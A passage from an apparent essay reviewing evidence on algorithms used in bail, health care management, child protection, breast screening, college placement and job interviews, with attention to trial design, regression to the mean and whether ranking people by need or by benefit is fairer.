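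Kleinberg and colleagues checked both of these possibilities. In their simulations, the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. This is good evidence against two of the most obvious excuses for the judges' errors. But the simulations can't account for aims that the data don't record, such as sparing a parent whose children have nobody else to look after them.

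*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that judges should make more individual decisions when morally relevant information isn't available to an algorithm. People might also consider a human decision more legitimate, even if it is less accurate. But the paper also cites a 2001 study that found simple decision trees with only a few cues could accurately model bail decisions in the UK. If a few cues explain most decisions, judges may make little use of the richer information that is supposed to justify their discretion.

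Jail can also change what people do afterwards, for instance because they lost a job. Liu and colleagues separate the question of how much total harm crimes, missed hearings and detention cause from the question of how bail changes a defendant's life. Many arguments about cash bail concern the second question, and predicting more accurately what defendants would do if released does not answer it.

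The same caution applies to doctors, who might avoid testing a frail patient for a heart attack because the patient could not survive the treatment.

### Why the return on an algorithm can be infinite

Ludwig and colleagues take the comparison a step further by asking how much an algorithm is worth for each dollar the government spends on it. They use the marginal value of public funds:

W / (E − C)

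W is what the people affected would be willing to pay for the change, E is the government's upfront cost, and C is what it saves. A value of 2 means people gain $2 for each dollar of net public spending.

For New York's bail decisions, they estimate each part as follows:

- **Fewer people in jail.** They assume 20,000 bail hearings a year and that judges release half the defendants, which leaves 10,000 people in jail. The simulation had suggested 40% fewer detentions. They assume that judges who only receive the algorithm's advice would achieve a quarter of this, or 1,000 fewer detentions.
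- **The gain to defendants.** They value each avoided stay at $3,200, made up of about $2,200 for freedom and $1,000 for higher earnings. The total is $3.2 million.
- **The saving to the government.** An average stay at Rikers Island, the city's main jail complex, lasts 115 days and costs about $1,500 a day. Since many costs stay the same when one person leaves, they count only 20% of this, or $34,500 a stay. The total is $34.5 million.
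- **The cost of the algorithm.** News reports put it at $2.7 million. They raise this to $4 million to allow for staff time, and assume that the city has to rebuild the algorithm every year.

The public also gains something, or at least doesn't lose, because crime and missed hearings do not rise. If we leave this out, the calculation is:

$3.2 million / ($4 million − $34.5 million) = $3.2 million / −$30.5 million

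Ordinary division gives a misleading ratio of about −0.1, because the government ends up with more money than it started with, which makes the denominator negative. When people gain and the government also saves money, economists define the ratio as infinite, since the gain costs taxpayers nothing. Ludwig and colleagues call this a "free lunch" and acknowledge that the infinity comes from the way the formula works. Adding the gains and subtracting the cost gives about $33.7 million a year, which is still very good for a $4 million project.

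### The same figures from the defendant's side

Defendants receive only $3.2 million of the $37.7 million in gains, or about 8%. The rest is money the city saves on jail.

The estimate also puts a low price on defendants' freedom, at $2,200 for 115 days, or about $19 a day. It comes from an experiment with bail in Philadelphia, which implied that a typical defendant would pay $1,000 in 2003 dollars to avoid 90 days in jail. People with very little money can't pay much for anything, so their willingness to pay is probably a poor guide to how bad jail is for them.

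Correcting the price would not change the result, because the ratio is infinite whether defendants gain $3.2 million or $320 million. The result does depend on how much the city saves. Ludwig and colleagues note that staffing at Rikers hardly fell even as the number of people held there dropped sharply. If each avoided stay saved the city only $3,000, the algorithm would have a net cost of $1 million and the ratio would be 3.2. If avoided stays saved nothing, the ratio would be 0.8, and the algorithm might look like a poor use of public money even though the same 1,000 people would be at home.

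City size matters for a similar reason. At $34,500 a stay, an algorithm that costs $4 million pays for itself once it prevents about 116 detentions a year. New York can easily prevent that many, but a small suburb with its own algorithm probably couldn't. The number of other people a city arrests has little to do with whether the algorithm leaves a defendant there better off.

The same imbalance is larger in the heart-attack calculation. Fewer tests and catheterisations would save Medicare about $4.8 billion a year, far more than any plausible cost of building the algorithm. Ludwig and colleagues include in W only what patients would pay to avoid the time and pain of needless tests, and they don't give it a dollar value.

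But the patients' side of the calculation also has to include health. Some high-risk patients would gain a test that could save their lives, while other patients would lose a test with a small expected benefit. If the total losses exceeded the gains, W would be negative, and the algorithm would be saving money by making patients worse off. This seems unlikely if the better ranking reaches many people whom doctors currently miss, but we can't determine it from the savings to Medicare.

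Ludwig and colleagues also consider an algorithm that chooses which workplaces safety inspectors visit. They estimate that it would prevent at least 15,934 serious injuries, worth $844 million to workers, and bring in about $209 million in extra tax. In this example, most of the gain goes to the workers the inspections are meant to protect rather than to the government.

### A case for trials

Ludwig and colleagues argue that the figures justify more research and careful trials, but they don't recommend that governments adopt these algorithms right away. They compare this to Congress's support for a large national trial of Head Start, a federal preschool programme, after a small, similar programme had encouraging results. This is a reasonable reply to many of the objections above, because a policy that might do a lot of good can be worth testing before anyone knows whether it will.

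They also limit their claim to algorithms that are "carefully constructed, properly aligned with the objectives of policymakers", and ideally rigorously evaluated. This restriction matters because buyers often can't tell which algorithms qualify, as the cost score showed. An algorithm can also serve a policymaker's objectives well without serving the people it evaluates.

The researchers' examples don't show that algorithms are usually a better investment than other policies. They chose the cases themselves, and 19 of the 130 policies in the collection they use for comparison also have infinite values. They say it would be premature to claim that algorithms do better on average.

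Much also depends on whether judges follow the advice. Ludwig and colleagues assume that actual releases would rise by 5 percentage points. They consider this cautious because early figures from the algorithm New York introduced in 2019 show a much larger change in the advice. On recent cases, the city's old tool would have recommended release for 31.7% of Black defendants and 41.1% of white defendants, while the new one recommends it for 83.9% and 83.5%, respectively.

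Later evidence suggests that judges do respond to recommendations. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright argues that judges have less to fear from a mistake if they can point to the recommendation. If so, an algorithm could help defendants even when it gives the judge no new information about them.

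But the response may not last. Ludwig and colleagues cite research from Kentucky in which judges at first released more low-risk defendants and detained more high-risk ones, then drifted back towards their old habits. In Virginia, researchers detected no change in jailing or crime after the state adopted an algorithm.

Judges who override an algorithm's advice generally don't seem to improve on it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. This weakens the argument that judges routinely see something important that the algorithm misses, at least for predicting misconduct, though some overrides may have served other aims.

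An algorithm's advantage will also shrink if the alternative improves. Ludwig and colleagues cite research on predicting police misconduct in which a complex algorithm did only modestly better than a simple count of each officer's past incidents. A hospital or court might therefore get much of the benefit from a simple rule, which would also be easier for the people it affects to understand and challenge.

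Ludwig and colleagues calculate a return for four algorithms, but only the one that places college students in courses has estimates from a randomised trial.

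## Trials of the help itself: do the patients a score selects gain from being selected?

A patient left out of a programme because of their score loses whatever the programme would have done for them, which may be a lot or nothing. Obermeyer and colleagues had to consider how much the programme helped because they judged the score by patients' health in the year it was meant to predict, and some patients had a nurse during that year, partly because of their scores. If the nurses had made people much healthier within months, a patient with a high score and good blood pressure might have been a success for the programme rather than a mistake by the algorithm, and comparing patients with equal scores would not have separated the two.

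Their checks ruled out a large effect of this kind, so the gap in health between Black and white patients with the same score can't have come mainly from the nurses' work. But the patients who were passed over could still have lost a little or a lot by missing the programme. It may have done little for anyone that year, prevented hospital stays without changing blood pressure, or helped only later. Because so few patients joined, it could also have helped them a good deal without distorting comparisons across the whole ranking.

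Obermeyer and colleagues noted that such programmes were widely thought to improve patients' outcomes while cutting costs. Less than three months after their audit appeared, a randomised trial of one of the best-known programmes found no fall in hospital readmissions.

### The Camden trial

Camden, New Jersey, is one of the poorest cities in the United States. The Camden Coalition, a local health organisation, used daily hospital data to find "superutilizers", people who were hospitalised repeatedly. Those eligible for its programme were less than 0.5% of the city's population but accounted for 11% of the city's hospital spending. The programme became famous after a 2011 *New Yorker* article by the surgeon Atul Gawande, and the federal government funded versions of it in other cities. At that point, the evidence that it worked was a before-and-after analysis of 36 patients and a non-randomised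 comparison involving 149.

*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) tested the programme by randomly assigning 800 patients to it or to usual care. Recruiters approached patients in two hospitals between 2014 and 2017. Eligible patients had at least one other hospital stay in the previous six months, two or more chronic conditions, and at least two further complications, such as homelessness, drug use or five or more medicines. The Coalition chose patients by these rules rather than by a risk score, but the reasoning was similar to that behind a cost score, which is to find the people who use the most care and help them.

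The help was substantial. On average, a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers visited patients at home 7.6 times, phoned them 8.8 times and went with them to 2.5 medical appointments. Half the patients stayed in the programme for more than three months.

Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme group had returned to hospital, compared with 61.7% of the control group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the programme's estimated effect was an increase of 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval, −6.0 to 7.6). The groups also had similar numbers of readmissions and days in hospital, and similar hospital charges.

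### Why the programme had looked so good

The share of programme patients with a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but it fell by about as much in the control group. The entry rules required an admission during the earlier six months, so the share started at 100% in both groups and could only fall. Without the control group, the fall would have looked like a large benefit of the programme.

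This is regression to the mean, the tendency of people chosen at an extreme moment to move back towards their usual level. Suppose 1,000 people each have a one-in-five chance of a hospital stay in any six months, purely by luck. A programme enrols the 200 who have just had one and does nothing for them. About 40 will have a stay in the next six months, so the programme will seem to have cut admissions by 80%.

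The choice of baseline can reverse the result. When Finkelstein and colleagues compared the six months after enrolment with a period 12 to 18 months before it, the programme group's chance of admission had risen by 29 percentage points.

A cost score is less exposed to this problem when it selects patients, because it predicts next year's spending instead of ranking people by last year's. But a hospital that judged its programme by comparing patients before and after enrolment could easily make the same mistake, and researchers still use this design. *Impact of an Interdisciplinary Care Program on Health Outcomes in Older Patients* (2025), which had no control group, reports that the rate of conventional hospital admissions among older patients with several illnesses was 46% lower in the year after they joined a care programme than in the year before. The programme may have caused some of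 that fall, but the Camden result shows that much of it could have happened anyway.

### What the trial could have missed

The Camden trial was large enough to detect a fall in readmissions of about 10 percentage points. It could easily have missed a fall of 3 or 4 points, which would still matter to the patients who avoided readmission. Usual care in the city was also improving, partly because the Coalition was running a campaign to get all patients a prompt appointment after they left hospital.

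Readmission is also a narrow measure of whether someone is better off. The programme raised participation in food assistance by about 5 points, which the Camden Coalition highlights on its *Randomized controlled trial* page. The researchers had no data on whether patients had better relationships with their doctors.

Another possibility was that the programme had failed to deliver what it promised. Only 28% of patients met the Coalition's targets of a home visit within five days and a medical appointment within seven. Finkelstein, Cantor and colleagues (2024), in *The Camden Coalition Care Management Program Improved Intermediate Care Coordination*, checked this using records for 561 of the trial's patients from Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. In the control group, 27.1% had an appointment within two weeks of leaving hospital. The programme raised that by 15.3 percentage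 points, and its patients had about 1.2 more appointments over the following year. Yet readmissions did not fall significantly, and emergency visits did not fall at all.

The programme got patients to the doctor, but that wasn't enough to keep them out of hospital. Jeffrey Brenner, who founded the Coalition, had already suggested that many of these patients needed housing and other support that did not exist. "We're coordinating to nowhere, essentially," he told the *New York Times*. The researchers could not measure how good the appointments were, so better care might have achieved more.

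### Did some of the patients gain?

Some patients can gain even when the average effect is near zero. In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) looked for such gains among the patients most likely to take part fully. Some of the researchers worked for the Camden Coalition.

The researchers trained a model on the programme group to predict, from facts known before the trial, which patients would take part. They then applied the model to both groups and compared the patients it predicted would take part. Comparing actual participants with the whole control group would have been misleading, because people who keep appointments probably do better anyway.

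| Returned to hospital within | All patients: programme | All patients: usual care | Likeliest fifth to engage: programme | Likeliest fifth to engage: usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 26.7% | 30.1% | 19.0% | 31.2% |
| 90 days | 47.1% | 50.6% | 38.0% | 51.9% |
| 180 days | 60.1% | 61.7% | 53.2% | 66.2% |

The large gaps on the right come from only 156 people, the likeliest fifth. The 13-point difference at 180 days amounts to about ten patients and was not statistically significant. The differences at 30 and 90 days were significant after adjustment, as was the total number of readmissions over 180 days. But Yang and colleagues tested several outcomes in many overlapping subsets, and some results would probably look significant by chance. The model was also trained only on the programme group, so it may have identified reliable patients better there than in the control group.

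If the result is real, a programme that selected patients for their likely benefit might turn away many of those in the worst circumstances. The patients most likely to engage were quite ill, and 68% had chronic lung disease, compared with 45% of everyone in the trial. But only 3.8% were homeless, compared with 9.8% of everyone in the trial, and none had a recent arrest.

### Other programmes and other patients

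Trials elsewhere have had very mixed results. Finkelstein and colleagues cite earlier programmes that cut readmissions by 15% to 45% among older patients leaving hospital. Those patients had less complicated lives than the Camden patients and, in most of the successful trials, had used hospitals only about half as much. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) cites randomised studies in suburban California, rural Tennessee and Philadelphia that found large reductions in emergency visits and hospital stays, and several other studies that found no effect.

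The evidence on dementia is similarly mixed. *The effect of psychosocial and healthcare interventions on reducing hospitalization* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, lists eight studies in which case management did not significantly change hospital admissions. One further study found fewer admissions for conditions that good outpatient care can often manage. *A complex intervention to reduce hospital admissions for people living with dementia* (2025) reports a German trial with 341 residents of 97 shared homes. The homes that received the programme had fewer hospital admissions over six months.

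These programmes differ too much for one average to be useful. A nurse who sorts out the medicines of an 80-year-old with heart failure does a different job from a team trying to help a homeless person, who might benefit more from a longer programme. *Hotspotters Project* (2025) describes a planned randomised trial of 12 months of integrated care for people who have problems in several parts of their lives and use emergency services heavily, but it reports no results.

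Without a trial of their hospital's programme, we can't tell how much the patients in the 2019 audit lost by being passed over. That programme enrolled people from ordinary primary care, most of whom were probably in less desperate situations than the Camden patients.

### How to estimate who would benefit

If only some patients gain, a health system would like to know which ones before it fills the places. In the notation of the theory section, it needs the expected value of Y(1) − Y(0) for people with characteristics X.

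The simplest method is to run a trial and, within each type of patient, compare those who got help with those who did not. A causal forest automates the search for useful types by averaging many causal trees. Each causal tree splits patients by whatever best separates those the help affects a lot from those it affects little, whereas an ordinary decision tree splits them by whatever best predicts their outcomes, such as the number of medicines they take.

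Health systems often have only their own records to judge whether the help worked. Liu and colleagues explain that using these records requires much the same assumptions as judging an algorithm on past bail decisions. Patients with similar records must be comparable whether or not they got help, and every type of patient must have had some chance of getting help and some chance of not getting it. The comparison fails if doctors refer the patients who seem most motivated and nobody records how motivated they seemed.

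The hospital in the audit never considered giving a place to patients who scored below the 55th percentile. Its records therefore could not show whether a nurse would have helped them, or whether it was wrong to exclude them.

Even a perfect trial needs far more patients to estimate the benefit for each type of patient than to estimate the average benefit. In the Camden trial, the estimated effect was an increase in readmissions of 0.8 percentage points for patients with two hospital admissions in the previous year and 1.3 points for those with three or more. The half-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, roughly twice the margin for the average effect. Halving that 14-point margin would take four times as many patients, or about 3,000, just to compare these two broad groups.

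Predicting need is much easier than predicting benefit. A hospital with 50,000 patients can look up how ill each of them became, which gives it 50,000 examples to learn from, but it can't look up how much any of them benefited from help.

### When need is a good enough guide

Sometimes a program can choose whom to help without estimating how much each person would benefit. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only has to predict rain, because an umbrella works for everyone who would otherwise get wet. Liu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to cash payments for people whom a model in Los Angeles identifies as likely to become homeless. If the money reliably prevents homelessness, the people most at risk gain the most. More generally, if help removes the same fraction of everyone's risk, ranking people by risk also ranks them by benefit.

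Liu and colleagues also describe cases where the lists differ. An American scheme gave unemployment insurance claimants a score from 1 to 20 based on how long they were likely to stay on benefits, and required those with high scores to attend employment services. Researchers built a model that predicted this better than earlier models in other states. They found that the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so better predictions of need would not have made the services more useful.

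In Cook County, Illinois, courts can attach conditions such as electronic monitoring to a defendant's release before trial. These conditions seemed to reduce missed hearings somewhat more for riskier defendants, which supports targeting by risk. But the estimated effect was larger for white defendants than for Black or Hispanic ones, so targeting by effect would have shifted supervision towards white defendants. Supervision could help defendants who would otherwise be in jail, but burden those who would otherwise be free.

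Another study that Liu and colleagues cite compared the two approaches for reminding college students to complete their financial-aid applications. Targeting the students least likely to apply may mean reminding some who have dropped out or decided against applying, and a text message won't change that. The researchers also developed hybrid methods that use both kinds of prediction.

### A comparison in care management

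Sheth and colleagues compared the two approaches in a care management programme for Medicaid patients in Washington State. The study included 9,266 patients, all in the top 30% for predicted emergency visits and hospital stays. From September 2024, staff at one group of clinics contacted patients in order of predicted benefit, which a causal forest had estimated from earlier records, while staff at the other group continued to contact patients in order of risk. Staff did not know which kind of list they had.

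Patients at the clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 months of enrolment than expected from the comparison, or about 1.1 fewer per person per year. This is a surprisingly large effect for changing the order of a contact list.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The health system and Waymark, the company that ran the programme, chose together which clinics would switch, based on which were ready. The study adjusts for constant differences between clinics, but not for anything else that changed at only one group of clinics that autumn. Several of the researchers also worked for Waymark, which earns money when such visits fall.

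The study's figures are also hard to reconcile. Staff reached only 31% of the patients, and those patients had 208.4 fewer visits per 1,000 months. That accounts for a reduction of about 64 across the whole group, so the other 28 would have to come from patients staff never reached. This could be chance, since both estimates are uncertain, or the clinics' visit rates may have been diverging for some other reason.

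Ranking by benefit also leaves the problem of choosing a label. This score predicted how many visits a patient would avoid, and a very ill patient who stays away from hospital has few visits to avoid. Such a score could therefore pass over patients with poor access to care, much as the cost score did.

### Ranking patients and services together

Computer scientists have also tried to make benefit rankings practical for health systems that offer several services at once. *Learning Who Benefits Most* (Zaccagnino, Girolamo and colleagues, 2026) presents PROMETHEUS, a system that ranks pairs of patients and services, such as home monitoring for one person and a case manager for another. It reports each patient's level of need separately, so a low place in the ranking does not imply that the patient is well.

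The system learns from an estimate of benefit for each patient. Let m₁ and m₀ be the patient's predicted outcomes with and without the service, Y the actual outcome, e the probability that a similar patient gets the service, and D equal to 1 if this patient got it and 0 if not. The estimate is:

(m₁ − m₀) + D × (Y − m₁) / e − (1 − D) × (Y − m₀) / (1 − e)

Suppose two similar patients are each predicted to spend 340 days of the next year out of hospital with the service and 335 without it, and a quarter of such patients get it. The first patient gets it and spends 350 days out of hospital, so the estimated benefit is 5 + 10/0.25 = 45 days. The second doesn't get it and spends 341 days out, so the estimated benefit is 5 − 6/0.75 = −3 days. The formula is right on average if the records are good enough, but it is extremely noisy for any one patient. PROMETHEUS therefore learns only from pairs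 of estimates whose difference is large relative to their instability.

Zaccagnino and colleagues tested the benefit ranking on simulated patients, whose true benefits they knew. It put about 80% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. When they checked the ranking against noisy estimates of benefit, which are all a real health system would have, the figure was only 54%, so a hospital could have a good ranking but little evidence that it was good.

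When the simulation included hidden reasons why some patients got a service, the share of pairs that PROMETHEUS put in the right order fell to 57%. Another test combined real records from an Italian health authority with simulated treatments and outcomes. PROMETHEUS achieved about 84% of the attainable benefit in two scenarios. In a third, where more of the services had no effect or did harm, it achieved 66%, and about 12% of its selections made the patient worse off. PROMETHEUS has not yet changed any patient's care.

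### Why the worst-off might come first anyway

Suppose a health system did know how much each patient would benefit from a nurse. One patient will have five hospital stays next year without a nurse and four with one. Another will have two without a nurse and none with one. Giving the nurse to the second patient prevents more hospital stays. But even with the nurse, the first patient would have twice as many stays as the second would have without one. Many people would think the first patient has the stronger claim, even though helping them does less good in total.

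Few people would give the nurse to the first patient if doing so prevented only a hundredth of a hospital stay, and this argument fails if the nurse doesn't help them at all. The Camden results suggest that this may sometimes happen. Giving a place to someone it can't help also denies it to another patient, who may be nearly as ill.

Liu and colleagues point out that putting the neediest first can also be easier to defend politically. They argue that institutions should choose this approach openly on moral grounds and not present it as the efficient option. The approach is also more practical, because a health system can check whether it reached its sickest patients but can hardly do the same for those who gained the most.

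Benefit also depends on what a programme offers. If homeless patients gained less in Camden, one reason may be that the team could book appointments for them but could not house them. Ranking patients by benefit would give their places to others, even if the programme's limits were the reason they gained less. Yang and colleagues point out that a programme can either select the people it already suits or change to help those it is failing. The Coalition has since added housing and legal help.

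A health system can also combine the two principles by setting a minimum level of need and then ranking the patients above it by benefit, as the Washington clinics did. This limits how much help ranking by benefit can shift away from sick people, but the minimum depends on a fair measure of need. Some care should probably stay outside the ranking. Zaccagnino and colleagues exclude palliative care from theirs because it has a different purpose, and say that their system must not control access to urgent or essential treatment.

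## Trials that randomise how people are evaluated

The Camden researchers randomised the help, so they learned what the programme did for the patients it enrolled, but not whether another way of choosing patients would have done more good. Researchers can also randomise the evaluation, by assigning some people to one that uses an algorithm and others to the usual one. They then compare how everyone in the two groups fares, including those who get no help.

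If the two groups are alike at the start, the difference between their average outcomes measures the average change in welfare, without anyone having to work out who benefited. The control group lets researchers compare the algorithm with real evaluators instead of simulated ones. The difference measures welfare only if the outcome captures what matters to people and neither group gains by using up places or attention that the other would have had.

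### Child protection in Colorado

American child protection agencies receive about four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, and they can't visit every family. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) report a trial they ran in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They investigate about 30%, and many of the other families never learn that anyone reported them.

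The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals between November 2020 and March 2022. Grimon and Mills randomised households into two groups, and the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child in one group but saw no scores for the other. Families reported again stayed in the same group. Workers did not have to look at the score or follow it, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

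The researchers then linked the children to statewide hospital records. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer admissions with an injury, a drop of about 0.03 per child from the control group's average of 0.17. Grimon and Mills also built an index of harm from six kinds of hospital visit that often go with maltreatment, including injuries, self-harm or assault, and avoidable emergency visits. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with the score. For comparison, children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the other children.

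Teams with the score did not investigate more families, so the gain probably came from choosing different ones. Children whom teams decided not to investigate later came to less harm if the team had the score. When investigators visited, they found injuries in about 11% of children if the team had the score, compared with 6% if it did not.

Teams with the score were no more likely than teams without it to investigate children with high scores. The score summarised a family's history, which workers otherwise had to look up, so having it may have let them pay more attention to the new report. In their notes, teams with the score more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new" and "immediate". Nearly all the gains were in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded some uncertainty. The number may have mattered less than the reminder to think about family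 history, but Grimon and Mills could not fully separate the two.

### How firm the Colorado results are

The fall in injury admissions narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068), and the harm index just meets it (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the index's six components before the trial, but not how to combine them. Counting each relevant hospital visit once gives a fall of 13% (p = 0.10). All six components improved, but one visit can count towards several of them, so this is weaker evidence than six independent improvements would be.

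The largest effect was on the worst-off children. The share of children in the top 1% of the harm index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, a drop of roughly 20 children. This result is statistically strong, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

Teams discussed families from both groups, so the extra attention to one group could have left less for the other. Grimon and Mills found no sign of this, though their estimates are imprecise. They also found no clear change in foster placements, but the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large one.

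Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores, but with it the rates were about the same. This result is imprecise because only 170 of the children were Black, and some of the groups compared may have had as few as 23 children. Across all Black children, the investigation rate fell by 13 percentage points with the score, but this estimate is also imprecise.

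Fewer investigations are good for these families if the children are just as safe. Grimon and Mills did not detect extra harm among Black children with low scores, but the group was so small that they could easily have missed it. They also estimated that differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

The main outcomes all concern the children. An investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for a family, but the trial counted investigations and did not measure how parents experienced them. A full account of how welfare changed would have to include parents, whose interests sometimes conflict with their children's.

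### A score that predicted removal

The score was trained to predict whether the agency would remove the child from home and place them in foster care within two years. Like medical spending, removal records what an institution did rather than what a person needed. The agency is unlikely to remove a neglected child if nobody investigates the case. A family with a long record at the agency has also given it more chances to find a reason for removal. Most of the score's predictive power came from the household's past contact with the agency. As with the cost score, leaving out race does not prevent this.

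The developers chose removal because it was one of the firmer signs of serious concern in the agency's records. Grimon and Mills checked the score against hospital records, which the developers did not have. Children with higher scores came to more harm, and the pattern was similar across the main racial, ethnic and income groups. This test is less demanding than the one in the 2019 audit, because a score can be informative within each group even if children from different groups with the same score face different levels of danger.

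The score also excluded the new report, because the developers could not use its text. A child with no agency history might be the subject of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. Another child might have a long history and a very high score, but a latest complaint that does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

### Would the score have done better alone?

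The law did not allow Grimon and Mills to let an algorithm make these decisions by itself, so they estimated what would have happened. They ranked the children in the control group by score and supposed that the agency had investigated the top 30%, the same share as before. They then estimated each child's harm as follows:

| | Score would investigate | Score would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
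| **Workers investigated** | Use the harm that occurred | Assume the child would have come to no more harm |
| **Workers did not investigate** | Subtract an assumed benefit from the harm that occurred | Use the harm that occurred |

Both assumptions favour the algorithm. Under this method, the algorithm can't do worse than workers without the score, because it isn't penalised for skipping children whom the workers visited.

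Even so, workers with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, unless an investigation had an implausibly large benefit. A rough calculation suggests why the benefit would have to be so large. Workers' decisions had almost no relationship with the score, so the algorithm would investigate about 21% of children (30% of 70%) whom the workers had not. To lower average harm by 0.05 standard deviations, as workers with the score did, those investigations would have to lower harm to these children by about 0.24 standard deviations on average. But more than half of the children in the trial had no hospital visit after their referral, and an investigation can't reduce hospital visits below zero.

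This is suggestive, but the difference between workers with the score and the algorithm alone is not statistically significant. The comparison also tests only one simple rule, which ranks children by their risk of removal. An algorithm that used the new report and was trained to predict serious injury might do considerably better.

The estimates of which children the algorithm would select for investigation are more reliable, because they don't require guessing what an investigation achieves. Used alone, the algorithm would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers without the score did.

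An agency could also leave most decisions to workers but require an investigation above some score, as Pittsburgh has done. Grimon and Mills looked at children with the highest score, 20, whom teams had decided not to investigate. In the control group, these children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a compulsory rule might have helped. When teams had the score, later harm among such children was only 0.1 standard deviations above average, so the rule would have had much less potential benefit, although the difference between the two groups is also uncertain (p = 0.07).

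### Breast screening in Sweden

Developers of breast screening software have a much better label than developers of foster care software, because a biopsy can establish whether a suspicious area is cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes software whose developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, including over 10,000 cancers identified from biopsies. The developers also marked places on earlier scans where a cancer was visible but radiologists had missed it, so the software did not simply learn to repeat radiologists' decisions.

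Two radiologists normally read every scan in the Swedish programme. In the trial, a computer randomly assigned each woman's scan to this standard process or to one that used the software. The software gave each scan in the second group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were about a tenth of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

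An early analysis by Lång and colleagues found that this cut the number of readings by 44%. Obermeyer and Emanuel predicted in 2016 that software would displace much of radiologists' work. This result suggests they were partly right, though a radiologist still read every scan.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results for almost 106,000 women. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups (specificity). Cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 per 1,000 without it. This 12% difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had set out to show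 that the rate was no more than 20% higher with the software, and the result narrowly met that limit.

The improvement in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, is a less direct sign of benefit than it seems. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the cancers that appear between screenings. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that includes the trial, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. The two percentages are therefore roughly:

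- With the software: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%
- Without the software: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from finding an extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening. Cancers diagnosed between screenings fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000 women, and the software's sensitivity would still have been 78.4% if they had not fallen.

Some of the other extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and finding them sooner may have made treatment easier. Others might never have caused trouble. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. It leaves a woman worse off, even though the diagnosis is correct, because she may have treatment she did not need. In the early analysis, radiologists found 41 more cancers with the software than without it, and 22 of these were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. In situ cancers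 are more likely to be harmless, though some become dangerous.

The final results also include encouraging signs. Gommers and colleagues counted 75 invasive cancers between screenings in the software group and 89 in the control group. For larger tumours, the figures were 38 and 48. These are the cancers that screening most needs to prevent, but the numbers are small, and the researchers report them only descriptively. A longer follow-up would be needed to learn whether the women lived longer.

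### Placing students in college courses

A college student placed in a course that is too hard may drop out, while one placed in a course that is too easy wastes time and money. Ludwig and colleagues describe a study in which Bergman and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to predict how well students would do in different courses. The algorithm improved placement, and the public-funds calculation was as favourable as it was for bail.

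The label, passing the course, is close to what students want, but the course a student is most likely to pass may not be the one that benefits them most. Suppose a student has a 90% chance of passing an easy course that earns no credit towards a degree, and a 60% chance of passing a harder one that does. A college that wanted the highest pass rate would choose the easy course, but the student might reasonably prefer the harder one. The credits students earn are therefore a better measure of whether they gained than the pass rate, which a college can raise by placing more people in easy courses.

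A college can also add places more easily than a care programme. If more students turn out to be ready for the harder course, it can often open another class, so admitting one student need not keep another out. More accurate predictions can then help everyone, provided the college sets a sensible cut-off.

### Job interviews with an AI

In the fourth trial, the algorithm interviewed people but did not score them. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied about 67,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether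 to offer a job.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |

The relative increases are 12%, 18% and 17%, all statistically significant. Only 15% of the company's surveyed recruiters had predicted more offers after AI interviews, while 36% had predicted fewer.

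One explanation is that the AI collected better information. Its interviews covered an average of 6.8 topics, compared with 5.5 for human interviews, and recruiters were more likely than the AI to end an interview early. But recruiters knew whether they were judging their own interviews or the AI's, so they may have marked the AI's applicants more generously.

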